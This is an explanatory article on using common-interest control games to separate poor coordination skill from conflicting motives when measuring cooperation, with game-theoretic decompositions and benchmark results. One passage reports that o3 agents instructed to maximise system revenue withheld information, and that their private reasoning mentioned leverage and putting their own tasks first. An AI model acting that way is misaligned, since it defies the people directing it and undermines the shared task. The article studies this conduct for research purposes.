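# Common-interest control games: separating coordination skill from conflicting motives when measuring cooperation

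## What is a common-interest control game, and why is one needed?

A common-interest control game is a version of a strategic task from which an experimenter has removed the conflict of interest, usually by giving every participant the same reward. It serves as a baseline for studying cooperation among people and among artificial agents. Groups often do badly at tasks in which their members' interests partly conflict, but a poor result alone does not show whether they would have done better without the conflict. Running the task again without it helps to separate lack of skill from conflicting motives. Losses that remain in the control game point to a lack of skill, while any additional losses in the original task point to conflicting motives.

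Suppose two skippers share a fishery that would yield 100 tonnes a year between them if managed well, but they land only 40. The cause may be greed. Each skipper earned more by fishing flat out whatever the other did, so both did, and the stock shrank. It may also be distrust. Each would have held back if sure that the other would too, but neither was sure, and neither wanted to be the only one with an empty hold. Or perhaps both wanted the biggest total catch and trusted each other completely, but coordinated badly, crowding onto one bank while another lay empty and staying in port in the same weeks. Somebody who sees only the catch cannot tell these cases apart, but the sensible response to each is different. A quota might help in the first case, an inspector in the second and a radio in the third.

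### Greed, distrust and muddle as games

Game theory gives each of these histories an exact form. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the others do, so a player who has one need not predict their choices. These definitions follow *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize. The paper also cautions that, in strict theory, payoffs capture everything that motivates a player. If they are only sums of money, a perfectly rational player may give some up out of concern for the other's income, so experimenters who set the money or points do not fully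 determine the players' motives.

The greedy skippers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates (holds back) or defects (fishes flat out). The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, and the dilemma requires that T > R > P > S. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these values, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and adds 2 to the partner's, whatever the partner does. Defection is therefore dominant, and two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

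Distrust has the structure of a stag hunt, a game named for two hunters who can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare. The Academy's example replaces the hunters with two generals choosing between peace and war. The table gives the payoffs in both games, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
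| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, since R is now larger than T. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating then yields 4p on average and defecting yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two generals who both prefer peace may therefore go to war because each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to an armed householder and an armed burglar meeting at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot first for fear that the other is about to.

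The muddled skippers have no conflict or suspicion between them. Their problem is closest to a pure coordination game, in which players only need to match or complement each other's choices and do not care which solution they reach. An example is a team of workers who do not mind who does which task, as long as the whole job gets done. Talking makes these games easy. Without it they can be hard, though people do better than one might expect. The Academy reports that when two people must each pick a positive integer and win a prize only if their numbers match, most tend to choose 1.

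Schelling argued that pure conflict, as in chess, is a limiting case, and that almost every real decision involving several people mixes conflicting and common interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) describes a range of games from pure common interest, where any gain to one agent goes with a gain to the others, to pure conflict, where any gain to one goes with a loss to the other. Mixed-motive games fill the broad middle. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two strategies each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by working together.

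A game can also move along this range while most of its rules stay the same. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of football, a team game that becomes mixed-motive if players are paid for each goal they score, because each player then wants to be the scorer as well as to win. A common-interest control removes the bonus but keeps the pitch, the players and the other rules, so that researchers can see how well the team plays without it.

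### Three kinds of control

Call the mixed-motive game whose failures need explaining the original game. In a shared-payoff version of it, every player receives the same number, usually the sum or the mean of the original payoffs: each skipper gets half of the combined catch. In an aligned-payoff version the players keep separate payoffs, but the act that is best for the group is also best for each player: each boat keeps its own fish, and the harbour charges a fee for flat-out fishing that outweighs the profit from it. A pure coordination game can serve as a looser kind of baseline. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), for example, a language model names any city in the world and earns a reward only if an identical copy of the model names the same city. (A companion condition pays only if the two cities differ.)

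Shared-payoff and aligned-payoff versions can keep the original game's moves and setting, so their scores can be compared with scores in the original. The city game has a different setting and isolates one part of coordination, guessing what a partner will choose. A pair could be very good at that and still be very bad at managing a fish stock.

"Common interest" has two technical senses, one stricter than the other. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use the strict sense, in which all players receive identical payoffs in every possible outcome. A shared-payoff version meets this test by construction. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, use a much weaker sense, in which a two-person game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The stag hunt in the table passes the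 weaker test because both players like 4, 4 best, but it fails the strict test because some outcomes give one player 3 and the other nothing. The prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. No pair of payoffs is best for both players, since a player who defects alone gets 3 and would do worse at 2, 2.

An experimenter who uses a stag hunt as the control removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but not the suspicion that the other player won't cooperate. Even in theory, agreeing on the best outcome does not guarantee that players reach it. Aumann and Sorin show that players get close to it if the game repeats many times and each player allows a small chance that the other is following some fixed strategy with a limited memory instead of maximising their own payoff.

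Agents with symmetric goals do not necessarily have a common interest either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents who both want a prize that only one can win. One could describe their goals in the same words, but their interests are opposed. They would have a common interest if they were on a team that won or lost the prize together.

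### Skill and disposition

Coordination skill is the ability of agents who want the same outcome to bring it about. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to choose what is good for the group when something else would benefit the individual more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, similarly distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Coordination skill has several parts. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, a language model may fail to recognise it, select it or carry it out correctly.

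Evaluators want to measure skill and disposition separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Letting players talk makes the number-matching game trivial, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, non-binding talk leaves defection dominant, so it won't get players who care only about their own points to cooperate. They also tested several mechanisms on four social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives work against the group, and the most effective was contracts that moved points between players according to what each did. In the stag hunt, however, where the players mainly had to settle on the better of two equilibria, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts were too complicated for these models to reason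 about, which would mean that a mechanism for fixing incentives had made the game require more skill.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, meaning failure among agents with the same goal, to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The same improvements may worsen conflict between agents with different goals. A developer who mistakes conflict for miscoordination will wait for a more capable model, which may cooperate less. Common ownership does not remove the ambiguity. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists poor modelling of other agents and mixed motives as separate failure modes even where one organisation configures and deploys every agent.

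The baseline results in *CoopEval* invite exactly this question. Tewolde and colleagues entered Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played one another in four one-shot dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, in which every point contributed grows to 1.5 and all three share it equally, so that the contributor gets back only half a point;
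- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner who may keep the returns;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other a little.

All the entrants except GPT-4o consistently defected, usually 100 per cent of the time. The average score across all six was 0.072, on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

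That number is weak evidence about the models' dispositions, because Tewolde and colleagues had instructed each model to maximise its own points. Defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so a model that defects in them is following that instruction correctly. Its defection doesn't show a lack of skill, and we can't infer much from it about how the same model would behave under a different instruction.

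GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to interpret. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. This may not reflect goodwill, because in some of its written reasoning it recognised that one action was dominant and then randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. Tilli warns in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that when agents are not very good at pursuing goals, neither "cooperation" nor "defection" need reflect strategic intention, and that cooperation that comes from incompetence can be falsely reassuring.

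Some indirect evidence suggests that conflicting motives are the main cause of low scores in such games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and in repeated play, groups with more of them earned less. If confusion were the main problem, better reasoning should have helped. This evidence is not conclusive, because training a model to reason may change its disposition as well as its skill, and the models without reasoning also defected in *CoopEval*.

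There is also evidence of a skill problem. In *CoopEval*'s stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the higher-payoff equilibrium. But this failure is a poor measure of how much skill contributed to their results in the four dilemmas, because the stag hunt is a different game and its players have a common interest only in Aumann and Sorin's looser sense.

In a dilemma with two players and two moves, one can at least argue from the payoff table that a failure to cooperate reflects conflicting motives, because a dominant strategy leaves very little to coordinate. A simulated fishery with hundreds of moves has no such table, and Tilli notes that complex scenarios make it difficult to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. A more direct check is to have the skippers share the whole catch equally. If their catch rises from 40 tonnes to 95, they could apparently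 manage the stock all along. If it rises only to 45, a quota alone would probably not have been enough.

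## How is a mixed-motive game turned into a common-interest one?

The simplest method is to share all payoffs, as just proposed for the skippers. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two cooperators earn 3 each, for a total of 6. A lone cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 5, for a total of 5, and two defectors earn a total of 2. If each player instead receives the total, cooperating against a cooperator earns 6 and defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 2. Cooperation therefore replaces defection as the dominant strategy.

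Giving each player the mean payoff instead yields 3, 2.5 and 1. The ranking is the same, so a rational player should behave the same way, but the mean keeps payoffs on the original scale, so mutual cooperation is still worth 3 to each player. This is convenient when the players are people earning money or learning algorithms that react to the size of a reward.

Identical payoffs are not enough to make cooperation dominant. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, note that one could judge a group by its worst-off member instead of by its total. If both players in the dilemma received the lower of their two original payoffs, they would get 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 otherwise. Their interests would coincide perfectly, yet anyone who cooperated with a defector would drag both of them down from 1 to 0, so mutual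 defection would still be an equilibrium. Even the sum works only if each act of cooperation raises it, which here means that 2R must exceed T + S and T + S must exceed 2P. Willis and colleagues write this condition into their definition of a social dilemma, and it allows them to prove that enough sharing always makes cooperation dominant. (Some games that other researchers call dilemmas fail the condition and stay hard to coordinate after conversion.)

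### A team game plus a rivalry

What exactly does sharing take out of the game? Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an exact answer for two players. Write A for the table of the first player's payoffs and B for the second's. Any such game is the sum of a team game, in which both players receive (A + B)/2, and a zero-sum game, in which the first receives (A − B)/2 and the second (B − A)/2. There is only one way to make this split. For the dilemma above it looks like this:

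| Outcome | Original game | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The team game is the shared-payoff version with the mean as the common payoff. In it, defecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the zero-sum game, defecting raises the player's payoff by 2.5 in either case. Adding the changes from the two games gives 2 and 1, the temptations to defect in the original dilemma. Sharing therefore removes the 2.5-point reward for getting ahead of the other player and leaves the smaller loss that defection causes to the average.

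An earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), describes the zero-sum part as a game about payoff advantage. The split also extends to larger groups. Every player receives the mean payoff in the common-interest part and their own payoff minus the mean in the other part, where the payoffs add up to zero.

Kalai and Kalai devised the split to work out what two players would settle on if they could sign contracts and pay each other, not for use in experiments. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and split the customers if they choose the same place. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them, although they could earn $680 if the $1 vendor went to the airport. The team game, which is the only part a control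 needs, gives each of them $340 for that arrangement. The zero-sum game, played well by both sides, gives the $3 vendor $100 and takes $100 from the other. Adding the two games yields $440 and $240, which the vendors can reach if the one at the beach pays the other $160.

Kalai and Kalai assume that payoffs are money or something like it, that players can transfer it one for one, and that a player's satisfaction rises in proportion to the amount. Without a common unit, the sum A + B has no clear meaning. Suppose we double the second player's points in the dilemma. That player's incentives don't change, since 10 is still more than 6 and 2 is still more than 0. But the totals are now 9 for mutual cooperation, 10 when only the second player defects, 5 when only the first defects, and 3 for mutual defection. The best outcome of the "common-interest" version is therefore one in which the second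 player exploits the first.

A flat bonus doesn't change how the outcomes rank, because it raises every total by the same amount. An experimenter who pays people in money can at least defend the exchange rate between the players' payoffs. An experimenter who gives points to two artificial agents has also chosen an exchange rate, perhaps without noticing.

### Potential games are something else

Another well-known decomposition gives a very poor control for the prisoner's dilemma, although it looks as if it should do the same job. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any finite game into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts. The paper describes the harmonic part as conflict between the players' interests, and the potential part, which would serve as the control, as interactions that could be represented as a common-interest game.

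A game is a potential game if a single function of the outcome, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The dilemma is a potential game. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the potential can be 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for one defector and 3 for two. If both players received the potential as their payoff, they would share one goal and keep exactly the same incentives to switch strategy, and their best joint outcome would be mutual defection.

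The gains from cooperation are in the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, which a player receives regardless of that player's own choice. This part is each player's payoff averaged over that player's own two moves, which is 4 if the partner cooperates and 0.5 if the partner defects. Subtracting these averages leaves the strategic part, in which a player facing a cooperator gets −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and a player facing a defector gets −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. The strategic part is all potential. The harmonic part, which supposedly represents the dilemma's conflict, is zero by the two-player formula of Candogan and colleagues.

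According to *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015), all symmetric games with two strategies are potential games, so the example is not unusual. Hwang and Rey-Bellet define potential games as those that differ from a common-interest game only by a nonstrategic part. They also study games that differ only in this way from both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. The dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is one of these. Defecting always gains a player exactly 1 point, so the same incentives arise if both players earn a point for every defector, or if each earns a point for defecting and loses one when the other defects. We therefore can't tell from incentives alone whether the players' interests in such a game are shared or opposed. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes potential games as having "aligned incentives", but this does not mean that individual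 incentives lead players to do what is good for the group.

Candogan and colleagues know of the split into a team game and a zero-sum game, but prefer their own because adding a nonstrategic part to a game does not affect it. That is an advantage for locating equilibria, which do not depend on nonstrategic payoffs, but it is the wrong property for building a control. A player who cooperates in the dilemma raises the partner's payoff by 3.5 on average, and this gain is in the nonstrategic part. Sharing payoffs works by making the partner's gain count in the cooperator's own payoff.

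The potential split also depends on payoff units. Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposition of Games*, show that it can change when one player's payoffs double or when a player gains a second copy of an existing strategy. For example, matching pennies is a game of pure conflict with no potential part, but it gains one if the experimenter adds a second button for the same move. The split into team and zero-sum parts also changes with rescaling, but not with duplicate strategies.

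### Sharing by degrees

An experimenter can reduce the conflict gradually instead of removing it all at once. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) do this with one number, λ, which ranges from −1 to 1. If a player scores X in the original game and their partner scores Y, the player's new reward is X + λY. At λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for their own score. At λ = 1 both receive the sum of the two scores, and at λ = −1 each gains whatever the other loses. The games at λ = 1 and λ = −1 are Kalai and Kalai's team and zero-sum games with every payoff doubled.

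The game is a negotiation over five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, the two exchange messages, and then each submits a private proposal. If the proposals are incompatible, both get nothing. Changing λ keeps these rules but changes the scale of the rewards. The most a player can earn in one game is 10 at λ = 0 and 19 at λ = 1, so raw rewards at different values of λ are not directly comparable.

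In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 + 3λ and defecting earns 5, so cooperation is better once λ exceeds two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5λ and defecting earns 1 + λ, so cooperation is better once λ exceeds one-quarter. Between these values, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. Partial conversion therefore produces a different kind of game, in which each player wants the other to be the one who cooperates.

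Reward exchange is a second graded recipe, and it works for any number of players. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

At s = 1 this is the original game. Rewards are fully shared when s, the weight on an agent's own reward, equals (1 − s)/(n − 1), the weight on each other agent's reward. This gives s = 1/n, so every agent receives the mean reward. With two agents s is one-half, and with seven it is about 0.14. At s = 0, two skippers would each own only the other's catch, and their interests would differ again.

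Unlike the λ formula, reward exchange leaves the group's total unchanged, because every point one agent gives away goes to another. For two players the methods are otherwise equivalent, with λ = (1 − s)/s. In *SocialJax*, a suite of simulated social dilemmas, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) set s to 4/5, 2/3 and 4/7 in a two-player game, so that a partner's point is worth a quarter, a half and three-quarters as much as one's own.

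Cooperation often becomes dominant with much less than full sharing. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. The level is three-quarters in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Raising the temptation payoff from 4 to 5, as in the dilemma above, lowers it to three-fifths. They also let agents choose whom to share with. In one three-player game, each cooperator gives up 1 point to provide 3 to the next player in a circle. Agents can keep at most three-fifths of their rewards if they must split the rest equally between the other two players, but three-quarters if each gives only to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

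### Games that unfold over time

The simulated worlds in which researchers train learning agents are usually Markov games, which have no payoff table to rewrite. A Markov game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given everyone's actions, what each agent can observe, and the reward each agent receives at each step. The conversion changes only the rewards. At every step, each agent receives the sum or mean of the rewards that all the agents would have received in the original game.

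Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, apply reward exchange to Markov social dilemmas, including one called Clean Up. Seven agents earn 1 point for each apple they harvest, but apples grow only while pollution in a nearby river is below 40 per cent. An agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river earns nothing for doing so, while the others keep harvesting. At s = 1/7, each apple gives all seven agents one-seventh of a point, whoever harvests it. The river still gets dirty at the same rate, apples grow by the same rule, and agents still can't see the whole map. In principle, sharing rewards at each step gives the same result as sharing them at the end, provided that all agents discount future rewards at the same rate, because the mean of their totals equals the total of their means.

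Keeping observations fixed is easy to forget, and a second hot-dog example from Kalai and Kalai can show why it matters. Demand at the airport is again 80 hot dogs. Demand at the beach is 155 on sunny days, which are one day in ten, and 30 on cloudy days. One seller earns $2 per hot dog but has no forecast, while the other earns 20 cents but always knows the weather. Acting separately, they make a combined average of $98.30 a day. Kalai and Kalai's cooperative version pools the sellers' knowledge as well as their income, and the total rises to $182.

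Suppose instead that the sellers share their income but cannot talk. Their best plan is to send the $2 seller to the airport every day and the other to the beach, which yields $168.50. Removing the conflict therefore adds $70.20, and sharing the forecast adds another $13.50. An experimenter who let the sellers share both income and the forecast at once would attribute the whole $83.70 to conflicting interests, though $13.50 of it came from easier coordination.

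### Aligning payoffs without sharing them

The last way to make an aligned-payoff version is to change how much cooperators get back from cooperating. The clearest example is a public goods game, in which each of n players has 1 point and contributes some part of it, c, to a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by k and divides it equally, so a player earns 1 − c plus k/n times the sum of all contributions. Each contributed point therefore returns k/n to its contributor. If k is between 1 and n, contributing helps the group but loses the contributor money, which is the dilemma. If k is above n, each contributed point returns more than one point to the contributor, so someone who cares only about their own income should contribute everything, whatever the others do.

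In the three-player game from *CoopEval*, k is 1.5. Setting it to 3.6 would make each contributed point return 1.2 points to its contributor, but it would also raise each player's earnings under full contribution from 1.5 to 3.6. To compare the two versions, an experimenter should therefore score both by the joint payoff, the sum of what the players' choices would have earned under the original rules.

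Reward exchange can align players' incentives in the same game without increasing the rewards. Willis and colleagues show that contributing becomes dominant once s, the share of their own reward that players keep, falls below k/n. This threshold is one-half for the *CoopEval* game, while full sharing would need s = 1/3. Between those values, players have separate incomes but no incentive to withhold contributions. In a variant where contributions beyond some threshold earn a lower multiplier, some values of s lead players to contribute exactly up to that threshold, which removes only part of the conflict.

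These recipes affect rank and income differently. Suppose that k is 3.6 and two of three players contribute everything while the third contributes nothing. The contributors earn 2.4 each and the free-rider earns 3.4. The free-rider would have earned 3.6 by contributing everything, so holding back loses them 0.2 points but puts them one point ahead of each of the others. Raising k does not change this lead, because the gap between two players' incomes always equals the difference between their contributions. In Kalai and Kalai's terms, for two players, a higher multiplier strengthens the team game and leaves the zero-sum game unchanged. Partial reward exchange narrows the income gaps but does not close them.

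If the three players split all their earnings equally, they earn the same amount as each other whatever they do. Nobody can finish ahead, envy a richer partner or resent a free-rider's larger income. Sharing therefore removes the motive to hold back that a player who mainly wants to beat the others still has when payoffs are merely aligned.

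## What does the difference between the two versions measure?

Joint payoff under the original rules puts both versions on one scale. To express losses as shares of that scale, an experimenter also needs its two ends. Let B be the best attainable joint payoff and F a floor, such as the joint payoff from random play or from mutual defection. If the agents reach C in the control and O in the original game, then

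coordination shortfall = (B − C) / (B − F)

conflict shortfall = (C − O) / (B − F)

The agents attained the remaining share of the range, (O − F) / (B − F), in the original game.

Suppose two simulated herders share a pasture that yields 100 points if they manage it perfectly and 20 if both overgraze it. Together they earn 40 points in the original game and 70 when they split all earnings equally. With equal splitting they fall 30 points short of the maximum, apparently because they coordinate poorly. They earn another 30 points less in the original game, apparently because their interests conflict. Each shortfall is 37.5 per cent of the 80-point range between 20 and 100, and the herders attained the remaining 25 per cent.

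The choice of floor changes these percentages but not the ratio between the two shortfalls. Random play often beats mutual defection in a dilemma, because random players sometimes cooperate by accident. If random grazing yielded 50 points and served as the floor, each shortfall would be 60 per cent and the herders would have attained minus 20 per cent. The raw joint payoffs are therefore worth reporting as well.

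The best attainable value is easy to read from a payoff table but may be hard to find in a simulated world. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, estimated it with a scripted policy. In their environment, ten language-model agents spend 20 rounds exchanging information they need to complete tasks. A simple calculation gives a maximum of about 200 tasks, but the script averaged 204 because information spreads among the agents as the game goes on. The control's own score cannot replace such an estimate, because agents with fully shared rewards can do worse than agents with partly shared ones, as Guo and colleagues found in Clean Up.

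### What the subtraction assumes

C − O measures the loss due to conflict only if both versions require the same skills and the agents face the same partners in both. If a model plays the control with copies of itself and the original game with strangers, the difference includes the loss due to unfamiliar partners. We also have to assume that the agents pursue the payoff the experimenter gives them, and that skill and motive do not interact.

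We cannot establish what agents are pursuing just by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that there is no unique way to split an agent's behaviour into a goal and a method of pursuing it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the ambiguity, and neither does observing the agent in more environments, such as a control game. Herders who earn 70 in the control game may be trying to maximise the shared payoff and falling short, or they may be highly skilled and care more about having the larger herd.

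Yadav and colleagues show how badly this assumption can fail. They told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue. Sending information to another agent cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing, so an agent that followed the instruction had no reason to withhold anything. Taken at face value, this is a control game in which OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9 per cent of the ceiling, a coordination shortfall of 83 per cent.

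When software answered every request automatically, so that o3 only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, it reached 94.9 per cent. It could evidently do that part of the job, but had lacked information from the other agents, which were also running o3. Of the private thoughts that o3 wrote before acting, 39.3 per cent explicitly mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such thoughts may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. Still, the problem looks mostly like one of motive, and an evaluator who trusted the instruction would have recorded it as a lack of skill.

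### When skill and motive interact

A third score, S, matters just as much as the herders' two scores. It is what perfectly skilled herders with the same motives would earn in the original game.

| | Conflict present | Conflict removed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual skill | 40 | 70 |
| Perfect skill | S | 100 |

Removing the conflict first adds 30 points, and perfecting the herders' skill then adds another 30. In the opposite order, perfecting their skill adds S − 40 points and removing the conflict adds 100 − S. Each change adds the same number of points in both orders only if S is 70.

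Suppose each herder would hold back if the other did, but neither can tell whether the other is holding back. With perfect skill, they would recognise each other as cooperators and manage the pasture perfectly, so S would be 100. Lack of skill, not conflict, would then explain the whole 60-point loss.

Suppose instead that each herder cares only about their own earnings and that overgrazing is the dominant strategy. They earn 40 rather than 20 only because they are bad at exploiting the pasture. Perfect skill would lower their earnings by 20 points, and removing the conflict would then raise them by 80. The original game and its control yield 40 and 70 in both cases, but training the herders would solve the problem in the first case and make it worse in the second.

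The same difficulty arises wherever several causes combine nonlinearly. In *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), Jansma gives the example of a climate model with 14 influences on temperature. Switching them on one at a time accounted for only 77 per cent of the warming measure they produced together. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend using the Shapley value, which is each factor's effect averaged over every order in which one could add the factors. For the herders who would cooperate with a cooperator, it assigns (30 + 60)/2 = 45 points to skill and 15 to conflict. For the selfish herders, it assigns 5 to skill and 55 to conflict.

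Jansma shows that calculating the interaction and dividing it equally between the factors gives the same answer. For the would-be cooperators, perfect skill alone adds 60 points, removing the conflict alone adds 30, and doing both adds only 60. The interaction is therefore minus 30 points, and dividing it equally takes 15 points off each factor's effect.

This calculation needs all four cells of the table. Running the original game and estimating the ceiling fills two of them, and a control game fills only one more. Even with all four, the average is a bookkeeping convention, and no intervention on the would-be cooperators would add 45 points. Someone choosing between training and changing incentives needs to know S itself.

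One way to estimate S is to have software supply a skill that the agents may lack. Yadav and colleagues did this in their automation experiment, but they automated asking for information and giving it separately, and the effects were far from additive. The smaller model o3-mini reached 50.4 per cent of the ceiling unaided, 92.1 per cent when software answered requests, and 17.2 per cent when software made the requests and o3-mini had to answer them. Automating requests therefore lowered the score by 33.2 points when o3-mini still had to answer them, but raised it by 7.9 points, to 100 per cent, when answers were already automated.

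Yadav and colleagues read the 17.2 per cent as evidence that o3-mini withholds information. But only 0.1 per cent of its private thoughts contained the kind of talk that was common in o3's. The share of ready tasks that it submitted also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent, although submitting a ready task requires nothing from anyone else. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. If so, the software that supplied one skill made the rest of the job harder.

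### Disposition, incentives and skills for conflict

Even a conflict shortfall that meets all these assumptions need not reflect an uncooperative disposition, because a player who cares only about their own payoff and plays perfectly can have a large one. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study an auction that shows why. Two agents bid for a resource worth 2 points. Each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it.

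In equilibrium, each player bids 0.5, gets half the resource and keeps 0.5 points. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9. That outcome is unstable, because either player could earn about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35. Selfish players therefore earn 1 point between them, while equally skilled players who shared their payoffs would bid almost nothing and earn almost 2. With a floor of zero, the selfish pair has a conflict shortfall of about 50 per cent and no coordination shortfall.

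The size of the loss depends on the rules. Yao and colleagues also use a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and every extra unit lowers the price for all of them. In their version, two identical selfish firms earn 89 per cent of the best joint payoff, but nine earn only 36 per cent, even though each firm is no greedier or less competent than before.

Economists and computer scientists measure such losses with the price of anarchy. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) defines it as the highest attainable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. This ratio is close to 2 in the auction and about 2.8 with nine firms. Suppose the floor is zero, and selfish agents reach the worst equilibrium in the original game and the best outcome in the control. Their conflict shortfall is then 1 − 1/(price of anarchy).

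The two measures differ in other cases. The price of anarchy follows from the rules alone and compares an equilibrium with the best outcome. The conflict shortfall describes particular agents, who may not be in equilibrium, and compares their original score with their score in the control. Both measures also depend on what counts as a loss. Yao and colleagues quote a known result that selfish bidding preserves at least three-quarters of the efficient value. That result counts the value of the resource and ignores the bids. By that standard, the two bidders lose nothing, because they use the whole resource.

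Researchers can compare O with the joint payoff that selfish players would earn in equilibrium. If the two are close, selfish incentives are enough to explain the result. If O is higher, the agents may care about one another or have found a way to sustain cooperation. *Unilateral Altruism* notes that groups in experiments often do better than selfish equilibrium predicts.

We learn more about disposition by comparing different agents in the same game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models scenarios about risks such as arms races, each structured as a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action with the best combined outcome for both sides 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. Both scored 100 per cent in scenarios without conflict. Both models faced the same payoffs, so incentives alone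 cannot explain the gap in the prisoner's dilemmas.

An agent's apparent disposition can depend on its instructions. When Yao and colleagues told agents running Gemini Pro to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled into the selfish equilibrium. In a different prompt, the researchers told the agents to seek the highest total over ten rounds and explained that lower bids would benefit everyone. They also advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match a partner who bid low and punish one who took advantage. With this prompt, the agents lowered their bids together and approached the best joint payoff.

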